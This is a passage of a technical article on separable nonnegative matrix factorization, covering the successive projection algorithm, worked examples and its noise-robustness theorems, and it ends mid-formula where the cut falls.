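# Separable nonnegative matrix factorization: algorithms, noise guarantees and the search for pure examples

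## Nonnegative factorization and the separability assumption

Nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF) describes every data point as a sum of a few shared ingredients in nonnegative amounts. *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis, 2014) illustrates it with a pixel of a satellite image. If the area in the pixel is 30% grass and 70% road, its reflectance at each wavelength is roughly 0.3 times that of grass plus 0.7 times that of road surface. The goal of NMF is to recover both the materials and their amounts from many such pixels, without a list of the materials. Researchers also use NMF to find topics in collections of documents and to separate the sources in a sound recording.

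In general, the best factorization is hard to compute, and several very different ones may fit the data equally well. Separable NMF is the special case in which every ingredient occurs by itself somewhere in the data. Under this assumption, an algorithm can find the ingredients in polynomial time, and there are proven bounds on the error caused by noise.

### The model and a small example

The model is X = WH + N. The n columns of X are the data points, each a list of m measurements. The r columns of W are the basis vectors, and H is an r by n matrix of nonnegative weights. Column j of H lists how much of each basis vector goes into data point j. N is the noise. Imaging specialists call a basis vector an endmember, and text analysts call it a topic. Textbook NMF also requires W to be nonnegative, but much of the theory of the separable case does not. Pan, Leplat and colleagues (2025) point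 out in *A Provably-Correct and Robust Convex Model for Smooth Separable NMF* that the nonnegativity of the weights is what matters.

Take three basis vectors, w1 = (4,0,0), w2 = (1,3,0) and w3 = (1,1,2), and five data points: the three basis vectors themselves, the average of w1 and w2, which is (2.5, 1.5, 0), and the average of all three, which is (2, 4/3, 2/3). Without noise, the matrices are:

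```
X = [ 4  1  1  2.5   2  ]    W = [ 4  1  1 ]    H = [ 1  0  0  0.5  1/3 ]
    [ 0  3  1  1.5  4/3 ]        [ 0  3  1 ]        [ 0  1  0  0.5  1/3 ]
    [ 0  0  2   0   2/3 ]        [ 0  0  2 ]        [ 0  0  1   0   1/3 ]
```

Suppose an analyst has only X and knows that r = 3. One correct answer is the W and H above. Another is to take the identity matrix as W and X as H. This factorization is also nonnegative and exact, but it describes the data differently. The fourth column, which was half w1 and half w2, is now 2.5 units of (1,0,0) plus 1.5 units of (0,1,0). Gillis gives the general rule that any invertible matrix Q for which WQ and Q⁻¹H are both nonnegative produces another factorization of the same data. Unless Q only reorders and rescales the basis vectors, the new factorization has a different meaning, which for text data would mean different topics.

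Apart from its ambiguity, NMF is hard to compute. Stephen Vavasis proved that exact NMF is NP-hard when r may grow with the data. For fixed r, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2011), in *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, found an algorithm that is polynomial in the size of the matrix, but its exponent is of order r²·2^r, and r²·2^r is already 72 for r = 3. They also showed that the exponent must grow at least in proportion to r, unless the logic problem 3-SAT has a subexponential algorithm. In practice people run local searches that improve W and H in turn. These often work well, but in general they are guaranteed at most to reach a stationary point, where no small change helps.

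### Three forms of separability

A pure column is a data column that contains one basis vector and no other, up to scale. Data are separable when every basis vector has at least one pure column. In the absence of noise this condition has three equivalent forms:

- H contains a scaled identity matrix: some r of its columns, in a suitable order, form a diagonal matrix with positive entries on the diagonal.
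- Every column of W is a column of X, up to a positive scale factor.
- Some r columns of X generate a cone that contains all the other columns, where the cone of a set of vectors is the set of their nonnegative combinations.

The first form implies the second because a column of H with a single nonzero entry d in position k makes the corresponding data column equal to d times wk. The second implies the third because every data column is a nonnegative combination of basis vectors. The third implies the first because, when the r generating columns are used as W, each reproduces itself with weight one, so H contains an identity matrix.

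The third form also shows why separability removes the ambiguity. An extreme ray of a cone is a direction that is not a nonnegative combination of the cone's other directions. If no basis vector lies in the cone of the others, the extreme rays of the data cone are exactly the r basis directions, and every factorization that takes its r basis vectors from the data must use all of them. This fixes W up to the order and lengths of its columns. In the example, the factorization by the identity matrix is still a valid NMF, but separability rules it out because none of the five data points lies in the direction (0,1,0) or (0,0,1).

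Without some such assumption, the factorization can be far from unique. Donoho and Stodden, in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, consider data in which every entry exceeds some positive number. The unit vectors generate a cone that contains all the data. If they are shifted slightly towards (1,1,…,1), they still generate a cone that contains the data, and each sufficiently small shift gives a different nonnegative factorization. If W may also have negative entries, any cone that contains the data lies inside a larger one.

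### From extreme rays to vertices

Many algorithms look for corners of a cloud of points, which are easier to work with than rays. Dividing every nonzero column of X by the sum of its entries turns the extreme rays of the cone into such corners. The entries of each of these columns then sum to one. The pure columns are data columns, so if they serve as W, the entries of each column of W sum to one too. Adding up the entries on both sides of xj = Σk wk hkj gives 1 = Σk hkj, so each data point is a weighted average of the basis vectors. The set of all weighted averages of some points is their convex hull, and the corners are its vertices, the points that are not averages of the others.

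Gillis and Vavasis (2012), in *Fast and Robust Recursive Algorithms for Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, write the same step in matrix form. Let D_X and D_W be the diagonal matrices of the column sums of X and W. Then X = WH holds exactly when X D_X⁻¹ = (W D_W⁻¹)(D_W H D_X⁻¹), so rescaling the data changes the lengths of the basis vectors and the sizes of the weights, but not the direction of any data column or basis vector.

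In the running example each column sums to 4 instead of 1, which keeps the numbers simple and doesn't change the geometry. All five points lie in one plane. The pure columns are the corners of a triangle, (2.5, 1.5, 0) is the midpoint of one side and (2, 4/3, 2/3) is the centre. We can identify the vertices from the coordinates. The first coordinate of w1 is 4 and no other point has one above 2.5, so w1 can't be an average of the others. The same argument works for w2 with the second coordinate and for w3 with the third. For larger data, Arora and colleagues use linear programming to test whether a point is an average of the remaining ones, excluding exact copies of it.

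Without rescaling, a mixed pixel can be mistaken for a pure one. Suppose the mixed pixel (2.5, 1.5, 0) lay in stronger sunlight and came out as (5, 3, 0). No average of the other points has entries that sum to 8, so this pixel is a vertex of the raw cloud even though it contains two materials. Dividing by the column sum puts it back on the side of the triangle.

Rescaling multiplies the noise in a column by the same factor as the signal, so a very dark pixel comes out looking normal but very noisy. It also requires positive column sums, which data with negative entries may not have. Pan and colleagues instead assume from the start that the weights of each data point sum to one. Gillis and Vavasis assume only that they sum to at most one, which allows for shadows and for black background pixels, such as those in images of objects in outer space.

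Separability means that the data and the basis vectors have the same convex hull. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (Barbarino, Gillis and Saha, 2025) treats this as the strongest of a family of conditions on how widely the data spread. The weaker conditions do not require pure columns. Roughly, the data must reach far enough towards the faces of the simplex (the triangle, when r = 3) for their hull to contain its inscribed ball, measured in the space of weights. Under these conditions, if there is no noise, the basis vectors are the corners of the smallest-volume simplex that encloses the data. The guarantees for noisy data are better close to separability, where the error bound grows in proportion to the noise, plus a term for the departure from separability. Further away, the bound grows with the square root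 of the noise.

### Pure columns, pure rows and what they mean

Some papers use "separable" for a condition on the rows of X. A pure row is a measurement to which only one basis vector contributes, so the corresponding row of W has one nonzero entry. In the example, every basis vector has a pure column, but only w3 has a pure row, because the third coordinate is zero in w1 and w2. The third row of X, (0, 0, 2, 0, 2/3), is therefore twice the third row of H. Transposing X turns pure rows into pure columns, so one algorithm can serve both cases, but they are different assumptions about the data, and one can hold without the other.

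The difference between pure columns and pure rows is clearest in text, when the columns are documents and the rows are words. A pure column is a document about only one topic, and a pure row is a word that appears in only one topic, which researchers call an anchor word. Gillis reports that the field considers anchor words the more reasonable assumption. When the columns are photographs of faces, pure columns make no sense, because no photograph shows only one feature, such as a nose. Pan and colleagues transpose the matrix in this case, so each facial feature must instead have a pixel that belongs to it alone. In a satellite image, a pure column is a pixel that covers a single material, which is plausible when pixels are small relative to the patches of ground. In a sound recording, it is a moment when only one source is active.

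For a neural network, each column is an activation, the vector of numbers that one layer computes for one input or for one token (a word or piece of a word). A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a passage being in French. A common hypothesis holds that a layer gives each feature a direction and adds up the directions of the features present. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so r is larger than m. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a combination, with nonnegative weights, of a few directions from a long learned list. The list corresponds to W and the weights to H. A pure column would be an activation in which only one feature is active, and whether trained networks produce any is an empirical question.

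### Noise level and conditioning

Real data are at best near-separable, meaning separable with bounded noise added. With the pure columns listed first, a near-separable matrix has the form X = W[I, H′] + N, where I is the identity matrix, H′ holds the weights of the remaining columns, and N is the noise. The noise level ε is the largest norm of any column of N, using the Euclidean (l2) norm unless the l1 norm, the sum of absolute values, is specified. Every observed column therefore lies within ε of its true position. The task changes from finding the basis vectors exactly to finding r data columns close to them.

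Even a little noise breaks the exact geometry. If noise shifts the midpoint (2.5, 1.5, 0) by 0.1 to (2.5, 1.5, −0.1), the point becomes an extreme ray, because no other data point has a negative third coordinate. The data then have four extreme rays although r is still 3, and an algorithm that lists all extreme rays would return this mixture as a basis vector.

The amount of noise that can be tolerated depends on W. The conditioning of W is the length of its longest basis vector divided by its smallest singular value, which is the minimum length of Wz over all z of length one. If some combination of the basis vectors nearly cancels, the smallest singular value is close to zero and the conditioning is large. In the example, the longest basis vector has length 4 and the smallest singular value is about 1.83, so the conditioning is about 2.2. Replacing w3 with (2.4, 1.5, 0.1), which still sums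 to 4 but lies only 0.1 from the plane of w1 and w2, raises the conditioning to at least 40. Noise of length 0.1 can then move the third pure column to (2.4, 1.5, 0), which is inside the cone of the other two and therefore indistinguishable from a mixture.

Papers differ in how they measure this. Pan and colleagues use the smallest l1 distance from a basis vector to the cone of the others, where smaller values are worse. That distance can be positive even when the basis vectors are linearly dependent, whereas Gillis and Vavasis require them to be independent. Error bounds from different papers therefore can't be compared without some conversion.

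### Early history

The geometry came from remote sensing. In 1993, *Automating Spectral Unmixing of AVIRIS Data Using Convex Geometry Concepts*, by Boardman, described pixels as points inside a simplex whose vertices are the endmembers. AVIRIS is a NASA airborne instrument that recorded 220 spectral bands per pixel. Boardman built on earlier work by Maurice Craig, who had looked for the smallest simplex around the data. Boardman's method did not need pure pixels. At Jasper Ridge, it found shade as one of five endmembers, though no pixel there was nearly pure shade.

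Two years later Boardman, Kruse and Green, in *Mapping Target Signatures via Partial Unmixing of AVIRIS Data*, searched for pure pixels directly. They repeatedly projected the whole image onto random directions and counted how often each pixel fell at either end. An average of other points cannot lie beyond all of them in any direction, so the vertices receive the high counts.

In *The successive projections algorithm for variable selection in spectroscopic multicomponent analysis*, Araujo and colleagues (2001) proposed a simple forward selection method for a different problem in chemistry, choosing calibration variables that overlap as little as possible. Their successive projection algorithm (SPA) later became a standard way to pick pure columns.

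Donoho and Stodden introduced the term separability in 2003, when they asked under what conditions NMF has only one solution. Separability requires each part of an image to have a pixel that no other part uses, which is in effect a pure row. They proved that the nonnegative factorization is unique if the data also contain every combination of the parts in every position. To test this, they drew 256 pictures of a stick figure with four limbs, each in one of four positions. A standard NMF program recovered all 16 limb positions, but the torso, which violates the conditions because it appears in every picture, left faint traces in several of the recovered limb images.

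Donoho and Stodden gave no algorithm of their own. Eight years later, Arora and colleagues published one that needs only the separability condition. It keeps the points that are not averages of the rest. To extend it to noisy data, they also assumed that each vector to be found lies at least a fixed l1 distance from the convex hull of the others. To their knowledge, it was the first polynomial-time algorithm for NMF with a proof of correctness under a nontrivial condition on the data. It is slow, however, because for n data points it solves n linear programs, each with a number of variables proportional to n, as Gillis and Vavasis observe. A hyperspectral image can have a million pixels, each of which is a data point.

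## The successive projection algorithm step by step

The successive projection algorithm (SPA) finds pure columns one at a time. It picks the longest column of the data, subtracts from every other column its component in that direction, and repeats on what is left. Barbarino and Gillis (2024), in *On the Robustness of the Successive Projection Algorithm*, call it a workhorse for finding the vertices of a simplex from data. It fits in a few lines of code, and a short proof shows that it finds every basis vector when the data has no noise.

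### The procedure

SPA works on a residual matrix R, which starts out equal to X. In the selection step, it finds the column of R with the largest l2 norm and records its index. In the projection step, it divides this column by its norm to get a unit vector u, then replaces every column v of R with v − (uᵀv)u. This orthogonally projects each column onto the space of vectors perpendicular to u.

```
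Input:   data X (m by n), number r of columns to pick
R = X,   K = empty list
repeat r times, or until R = 0:
    p = index of the longest column of R
    u = R(:,p) / length of R(:,p)
    R = R - u (uᵀ R)
    append p to K
Output:  K; the columns of X listed in K are the estimate of W
```

The estimate of W consists of the chosen columns of the original data, not their residuals. Solving a convex problem, nonnegative least squares, then gives H, the nonnegative weights that combine the chosen columns to approximate each data column as closely as possible.

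Projection sets the chosen column and all its multiples to zero. Without noise, SPA therefore picks only one pure grass pixel from a satellite image, even if the image contains thousands.

If r is known, SPA stops after r rounds. If it is unknown, Gillis and Vavasis suggest stopping when the norm of the residual, or of the last column picked, falls below some threshold. SPA has no other parameters to tune. The early picks do not depend on r, so going from 10 basis vectors to 12 takes two more rounds and no recomputation. The drawback of picking columns in sequence is that SPA never revises a pick. Vu Thanh (2024) notes in *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* that later rounds cannot make up for an early mistake, and that running SPA again gives the same answer.

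### The example by hand

In the running example, w1 = (4,0,0), w2 = (1,3,0) and w3 = (1,1,2), and the two mixtures are the midpoint (2.5, 1.5, 0) and the centre (2, 4/3, 2/3). The squared lengths of the residuals change as follows.

| Data column | At the start | After projecting out w1 | After projecting out w2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| w2 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| w3 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Midpoint of w1 and w2 | 8.5 | 2.25 | 0 |
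| Centre | 6.22 | 2.22 | 0.44 |

Taking the three longest columns of X would give w1, w2 and the midpoint, which is a mixture. It would miss w3, the shortest of the five columns.

SPA also begins with w1. Because w1 lies along the first axis, projecting it out sets the first coordinate of every column to zero. The midpoint becomes (0, 1.5, 0) and w3 becomes (0, 1, 2). Most of the midpoint's length came from w1, so it loses nearly three quarters of its squared length, while w3 loses only a sixth and is now longer than both mixtures. The longest residual is that of w2, (0, 3, 0), so SPA picks w2 and projects it out, which sets the second coordinate to zero as well. The midpoint is now zero. Only w3, at (0, 0, 2), and the centre, at (0, 0, 2/3), are still nonzero, and SPA picks w3. After that the whole residual is zero, so an analyst who did not know r can conclude that it is 3.

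The lengths of the three chosen residuals were 4, 3 and 2. Their product, 24, is the volume of the parallelepiped (the slanted box) with edges w1, w2 and w3. The product always equals the volume, because each residual length is the height of the new edge above the span of the earlier ones. So at every step SPA picks the column that gives the largest volume with those already chosen. Picking the three longest columns instead would give zero volume here, because they lie in one plane through the origin.

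### Why it works without noise

SPA returns exactly one pure column for each basis vector if the data are separable and noise-free, the columns of W are linearly independent, and the weights of each data column sum to at most one.

To see that the first pick is pure, take any data column Wh, with weights h1, …, hr. If they sum to less than one, assign the remaining weight h0 to the origin and write w0 = 0. The data column is now a weighted average of the points w0, w1, …, wr, and its squared length is

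‖Σ hk wk‖² = Σ hk‖wk‖² − Σj<k hj hk‖wj − wk‖².

The first term on the right is an average of squared lengths, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The second term subtracts a positive amount whenever two different points both have weight. For the midpoint, the formula gives a squared length of (16 + 10)/2 − 18/4 = 8.5. A mixture of two or more different basis vectors is therefore always strictly shorter than the longest basis vector, and so is a pure column scaled down towards the origin. This means the longest data column must be one of the basis vectors.

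This formula relies on strict convexity, which means that the function's value at an average of different points is lower than the average of its values at those points. Such a function can reach its maximum over a convex hull only at a vertex.

It remains to show that the same argument applies after a projection. Suppose SPA has picked wr, and let P be the matrix that projects it out. Projection is linear, so the residual is PX = (PW)H. The weights in H are unchanged, but Pwr is zero, so any weight a data column had on wr is now on the origin. The other projected vectors are still linearly independent. If some nontrivial combination of Pw1, …, Pwr−1 were zero, the same combination of w1, …, wr−1 would be a multiple of wr, which contradicts the independence of W. The remaining r − 1 vectors are therefore distinct and nonzero, so the longest residual again belongs to a pure column, for a basis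 vector that SPA has not yet picked. By induction, SPA finds all r basis vectors in r rounds and leaves a residual of zero.

Ties are harmless here because only pure columns can tie for the greatest length. Gillis and Vavasis break them by choosing the column that was longer in the original data. In his survey, Gillis gives a version of the same proof based on the triangle inequality and adds that the independence of W's columns is necessary as well as sufficient.

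### Negative entries and uneven brightness

The proof does not require W to be nonnegative. It uses nonnegative weights and properties of vector lengths that hold whatever the signs of the entries. The induction relies on this generality, because projection can produce negative entries even when the data have none. In the example, if SPA had started with w2, w1 would have become (3.6, −1.2, 0).

Weights that sum to less than one are harmless because they pull a column towards the origin, where squared length is smallest. If the midpoint pixel lay in half shade, at (1.25, 0.75, 0), it would be even less likely to be picked. Sums above one are a problem because they lengthen the column. The sunlit version of this pixel, (5, 3, 0), has a squared length of 34, and SPA would pick it first. When pure columns of one material differ in brightness, wk must denote the longest of them, and the condition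 on the weights then requires that no mixture be brighter than the corresponding average of the brightest pure columns.

For nonnegative data, rescaling each column to sum to one enforces this condition on the weights. Gillis (2013) observes in *Successive Nonnegative Projection Algorithm for Robust Nonnegative Blind Source Separation* that hyperspectral images often come close to meeting it without rescaling, because the weights are the fractions of a pixel that each material covers. If negative entries rule out rescaling, SPA still runs, but the analyst has to assume the condition holds.

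### Cost

In each round, computing the squared lengths takes about 2mn arithmetic operations, computing the products uᵀR takes another 2mn, and the subtraction takes 2mn more. The total over r rounds is about 6mnr operations, which is proportional to the number of data points. The algorithm stores a single m by n matrix.

Gillis and Vavasis save most of this work with Pythagoras' theorem:

‖v − (uᵀv)u‖² = ‖v‖² − (uᵀv)².

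The selection step uses only the lengths of the residuals, so a program can keep a list of n squared lengths and subtract (uᵀv)² from each one every round. In the example, the first direction is u = (1,0,0), and the squared length of the midpoint drops by 2.5² = 6.25, from 8.5 to 2.25. Each new u is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so uᵀv is the same for an original column as for its residual, and the program never has to form R. It projects only the column it has just picked, which reduces the total to about 2mnr operations plus a term of order mr². For an image with a million pixels, 200 bands and 15 endmembers, that is about six billion operations.

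Avoiding computing the residual explicitly helps most when the data are sparse. A table of word counts is mostly zeros, but a single projection can make most entries of its residual nonzero. If SPA never forms the residual, it needs about r passes over the nonzero entries of X.

On a 2 GHz laptop, Gillis and Vavasis ran the faster version on a hyperspectral image with 188 bands and 47,750 pixels. It picked 15 columns in less than half a second, about 20 times faster than the direct version. Picking 20 columns from a 19,949 by 43,586 text matrix, built from a collection of newsgroup posts, took about half a second. The subtraction loses accuracy when a column is almost parallel to u, but such a column has almost no residual, so it is not a candidate for the next pick. Both versions chose the same columns in all their tests, which included 40,000 random matrices.

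SPA is often the step of a longer computation that needs the fewest operations. *Mixed Membership sub-Gaussian Models* (2026) reduces each of n data points to K coordinates and then applies SPA, which takes on the order of nK² operations. The earlier step of computing the inner products of all pairs of points takes on the order of n²p operations, where p is the number of measurements per point.

### Other ways to measure length

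The proof depends on strict convexity, so other functions can take the place of squared length. Gillis and Vavasis analyse a whole family of them. A function f in this family is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere. It is also strongly convex, which means that for some μ > 0 and every δ between 0 and 1,

f(δx + (1−δ)y) ≤ δf(x) + (1−δ)f(y) − (μ/2)δ(1−δ)‖x − y‖².

Finally, its gradient changes by at most L times the distance between two points. These conditions keep f between μ/2 and L/2 times the squared length. The error bounds for noisy data depend on the ratio L/μ and are better when it is smaller. Up to a constant factor, squared length is the only function for which the ratio is 1.

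The l1 norm does not belong to the family. In the running example, every column has nonnegative entries that sum to 4, so all five columns have the same l1 norm and a mixture is as likely to be picked as a pure column. Rescaling nonnegative data to unit column sums always creates this tie. The largest absolute entry also fails, because it is 1 for the basis vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) and for their midpoint (1, 0.5). The lp norms with p strictly between 1 and infinity do work.

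Some of these alternatives are less sensitive than squared length to a few very large entries. On a small test matrix, Gillis and Vavasis found that SPA with squared length recovered the basis vectors for perturbations up to 0.69. The limit was 0.96 with p = 1.5, 0.31 with p = 4, and 1.15 with the sum of xi²/(1 + |xi|). So the function with the best general bound need not be the best for a given matrix. Gillis and Vavasis left the choice of function for further research.

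Another option for f is xᵀQx, where Q is a positive definite matrix, which stretches some directions before measuring length. Gillis (2019), in *Successive Projection Algorithm Robust to Outliers*, points out that f may change from one pick to the next, because the analysis treats each step separately. Vu Thanh did this by drawing a new random Q for every pick, and ran the resulting algorithm 30 times on each of five hyperspectral images. The best of the 30 runs had a lower reconstruction error than SPA on every image. On the Samson image, the error fell from 6.5% to 4.0%. The median run was about as good as SPA on four images and worse on the fifth (3.5% against 2.7%), so most of the gain came from having 30 attempts instead of one.

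### One algorithm under several names

SPA picks the same columns as QR factorization with column pivoting, which Golub and Businger had developed earlier in numerical analysis. Araujo and colleagues, who named SPA in chemistry, remarked that it seemed more robust than genetic algorithms but could not prove it. Ren and Chang rediscovered it in remote sensing as the automatic target generation process (ATGP). Chan and colleagues tried to enclose as much volume as possible and arrived at the same procedure, which they applied after reducing the dimension of the data. They called it successive volume maximization (SVMAX). Another imaging method, TRI-P, uses lp norms, although its designers tested only p = 2.

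Gillis and Vavasis offered an explanation for earlier experiments in which ATGP was more accurate than two popular competitors: the 1995 method of Boardman, Kruse and Green, and vertex component analysis (VCA), which alternates selection and projection as SPA does. Both competitors pick the column that lies furthest in a random direction, which amounts to maximising a linear function. This works on exact data, but a linear function is not strictly convex, so it may favour a true vertex over a nearby mixture by an arbitrarily small margin, which a little noise can reverse.

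The volume interpretation also makes SPA useful for data that is not separable. Çivril and Magdon-Ismail studied how to choose r columns of an arbitrary matrix so that their convex hull has the largest volume. They proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result more than a logarithmic factor better than SPA's. So even when there are no pure columns, SPA returns columns that are spread far apart, though they are not guaranteed to be close to the basis vectors.

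Statisticians call the task vertex hunting. *Improved Algorithm and Bounds for Successive Projection* (Jin, Moryoussef and colleagues, 2024) lists applications to gene expression in cells, topics in text, and networks whose members belong to several communities.

### The rank limit

Each projection removes one dimension from the data. The columns of X span a space of dimension rank(W), so after rank(W) rounds every remaining column is zero. SPA can therefore return at most rank(W) columns, even without noise.

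Barbarino and Gillis illustrate this with a triangle in the plane whose corners are (−1,−1), (1,0) and (0,1). SPA first picks (−1,−1), the corner with the largest norm. Projecting it out turns the other two into (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which lie on one line through the origin. Whichever SPA picks next, projecting it out turns the other into zero, so SPA cannot find the third corner.

This can also happen with nonnegative data. Add a fourth basis vector w4 = (3,0,1) to the running example. Its entries also sum to 4, and the four points are the corners of a quadrilateral. SPA picks w1, w2 and w3 as before and then stops, because three independent vectors already span the whole space. Here w4 = (2/3)w1 − (1/6)w2 + (1/2)w3, and the negative coefficient means that no nonnegative weights can produce w4 from the other three. But orthogonal projection removes all linear combinations of the chosen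 columns, including those with negative coefficients, so it reduces w4 to zero.

Gillis and Vavasis consider full rank a mild requirement in imaging and text analysis, where researchers usually assume it anyway because the weights H are typically not unique without it. The vertices can still be well defined without full rank, as they are in the quadrilateral. Other algorithms can find them by translating the data first, if only one vertex is missing, or by requiring nonnegative weights in the projection. The limit matters more for neural networks in superposition, where r is larger than m, because SPA can return at most m feature directions even if every feature has a perfectly pure example.

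## How much noise the successive projection algorithm tolerates

Noise lengthens some columns and shortens others, so the longest column of a noisy data set may be a mixture. Gillis and Vavasis proved that SPA still picks columns close to the basis vectors if the noise is small enough. Remote sensing specialists already had many algorithms for finding pure pixels, but Gillis and Vavasis knew of none with such a proof. Their proof allows very little noise when W is badly conditioned, and for more than ten years it was unclear whether SPA could tolerate more than they had proved.

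### The theorem

Let K be the length of the longest basis vector and σ the smallest singular value of W, so that the conditioning is K/σ. The assumptions about W and H are the same as in the noiseless case. For SPA with squared length and r of at least 2, the theorem requires the noise level to satisfy

ε < σ · min( 1/(2√(r−1)), 1/4 ) / (1 + 80K²/σ²).

Under this condition the r picks match the r basis vectors one to one, and each picked column lies within

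ε · (1 + 80K²/σ²)

of its basis vector. The same factor limits the noise and multiplies the error. The table gives some values for ten basis vectors, the longest of which has length 1.

| σ | Factor 1 + 80K²/σ² | Noise must be below | Error bound at that noise level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 0.002 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 321 | 0.0003 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 1,281 | 0.00003 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 8,001 | 0.000002 | 0.02 |

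The first row is the best possible case, since σ can equal K only if the basis vectors are perpendicular and equally long. Each halving of σ cuts the permitted noise by a factor of nearly eight, because the permitted noise is roughly proportional to σ³. The number of basis vectors matters much less. Increasing it from 10 to 100 with the same K and σ divides the permitted noise by about 3.3 and leaves the error factor unchanged.

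In the running example, K is 4 and σ is about 1.83, so the theorem permits noise up to about 0.0012. A direct check shows that the first round tolerates far more. Noise of length ε changes a column's length by at most ε. The longest pure column has length 4 and the longest mixture has length 2.92, so the algorithm cannot select a mixture in this round unless ε is at least 0.54. The theorem is stricter because it must hold for every possible set of mixtures of these three basis vectors and every way of placing the noise.

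### How the proof works

The proof first bounds how far a mixture's squared length falls below K² when there is no noise. Let ω be the smaller of the length of the shortest basis vector and 1/√2 times the smallest distance between two basis vectors. In the running example these are 2.45 and 2, so ω is 2. In general ω is at least σ. If no basis vector has more than 1 − t of the weight in a mixture, for some t up to one half, then strong convexity implies that the mixture's squared length is below K² by at least t(1−t)ω², which is at least tω²/2.

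Noise raises the squared length of a mixture by at most 2Kε + ε², which is no more than 3Kε, and lowers that of the longest pure column by at most 2Kε, so it narrows the gap between them by at most 5Kε. If t = 10Kε/ω², the gap without noise is at least that large, so SPA does not pick the mixture. The column it picks must therefore have at least 1 − t of its weight on a single basis vector. The rest of the weight can move the column away from that vector by at most 2Kt = 20K²ε/ω². Adding the noise in the column itself gives an error of at most ε(1 + 20K²/ω²) for the first pick.

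Later rounds are harder to control because projection shortens the remaining basis vectors and may bring them closer together. The picked column is also not exactly equal to its basis vector, so projecting it out leaves a remainder of that vector, no longer than the difference between the two.

A theorem on the interlacing of singular values deals with the first difficulty. It guarantees that after k projections, the (r−k)th singular value of the projected W is still at least σ. Ignoring the remainders of the k vectors already found can lower this value by at most √k times the length of the longest remainder. The term 1/(2√(r−1)) in the noise condition keeps that loss below σ/2, so ω is at least σ/2 in every round and 20K²/ω² is at most 80K²/σ². The other term, 1/4, keeps every remainder less than half as long as any basis vector that SPA has yet to find, so SPA cannot select a remainder.

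The errors do not multiply from one round to the next, because projection changes W but not H. If a column has 1 − t of its weight on one basis vector after nine projections, it has the same weight on that vector in the original data. The bound for the tenth pick is therefore no worse than the bound for the second.

### The first pick, and two basis vectors

Barbarino and Gillis found that this argument gives a looser bound than necessary in the first round. Suppose two basis vectors are a distance d apart, and consider a mixture that lies a fraction t of the way from the longer one to the other, with t at most one half. Its squared length is below K² by at least t(1−t)d². The algorithm can pick this mixture only if its noiseless length is greater than K − 2ε, which requires t to be at most about 8Kε/d². The older proof multiplies the misplaced weight t by 2K, the greatest possible distance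 between two basis vectors. But the mixture is only td from the longer vector, which is at most about 8Kε/d. When the two basis vectors are close together, noise can shift the pick by a large fraction of the distance between them, but that distance is short.

This removes one factor of K/σ. After allowing for mixtures of more than two vectors, Barbarino and Gillis bound the first pick's error by 33(K/σ)ε if ε is below σ²/(8K). With K = 1 and σ = 0.25, the first pick is within 132ε of a basis vector, compared with 1,281ε in the older theorem.

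If r is 2, the improvement extends to the whole run. The first projection leaves one basis vector and a short remainder of the other. Mixtures now lie between a long vector and a much shorter one, and length falls steadily from the first to the second, so a little noise cannot shift the pick far. Both errors are at most 33(K/σ)ε if ε is below σ²/(196K). When K/σ = 10, this condition allows about 16 times as much noise as the older one, and the error factor drops from 8,001 to 330. Factorizations with r = 2 are used, for example, to segment medical images and to divide the pixels of a hyperspectral image into clusters.

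### Three basis vectors that attain the square

For three or more basis vectors, the square cannot be removed. Barbarino and Gillis proved this with a family of examples in which SPA's second pick has an error of at least a constant times (K/σ)²ε. For K = 1 the basis vectors are

w1 = (1, 0, 0), w2 = (0, 1/2, −δ), w3 = (1/2, 1/2, δ),

where δ is below 1/4 and the noise level is below δ²/3. The data contain one pure column for each basis vector and a single mixture of w2 and w3.

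With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.002, the mixture is 88.5% w2 and 11.5% w3. The noise pushes the mixture outwards and the pure columns of w2 and w3 inwards, each by 0.002.

| Observed column | Coordinates | Length | Length after projecting out w1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure w1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Pure w2, with noise | (0, 0.498, −0.100) | 0.508 | 0.508 |
| Pure w3, with noise | (0.5, 0.498, 0.100) | 0.713 | 0.508 |
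| Mixture, with noise | (0.057, 0.502, −0.077) | 0.511 | 0.508 |

SPA picks w1 first. Projecting it out removes the first coordinate, and the other three columns then have exactly the same length, so SPA may pick the mixture. For this family, the error is at least ε/(4δ²) − ε, which is 0.048 here. The actual distance from the mixture to w2 is about 0.062, or 31 times the noise.

The problem comes from the first projection, which reduces the distance between w2 and w3 from 0.54 to 0.2 and leaves them nearly parallel, at (0.5, −0.1) and (0.5, 0.1). On the segment between them, the length falls only from 0.51 at the ends to 0.5 in the middle, so very little noise is enough to make a mixture as long as the ends. This mixture is only 0.023 from w2 in the projected plane, but SPA returns the original column, where the first coordinate adds another 0.057 to the difference. The smaller δ is, the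 more of the distance between w2 and w3 the projection removes.

For δ = 0.1, the conditioning is about 7.5 and the formula gives an error of at least 24ε. For δ = 0.05, the conditioning is about 15 and the error is at least 99ε, so doubling the conditioning roughly quadruples the error. This holds for arbitrarily small noise, including noise well within the older theorem's limit.

The result settles the exponent in the error bound but leaves the constant open. An error of 24ε at a conditioning of 7.5 is about 0.4(K/σ)²ε, whereas the constant in the theorem is 80. The example concerns only the size of the error, so it does not show that the noise has to be as small as the theorem requires for the picks to be any good.

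### A bound that ignores position

Jin and colleagues objected to σ for another reason, which is that it depends on where the data lie. If a triangle in three-dimensional space moves towards the origin without changing shape, σ can fall to zero, because σ is at most √r times the distance from the origin to the centre of the triangle. The bound then becomes useless, although the corners are as easy to see as before. Jin and colleagues argued that finding them should be hard only when the triangle is nearly flat. They therefore replaced σ with σ_(r−1), the second-smallest singular value of W, which stays away from zero as long as the triangle is not too flat. For sufficiently small noise, their theorem puts the error at no more than

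β · (1 + 30(K/σ_(r−1)) · max(1, K/σ_(r−1))).

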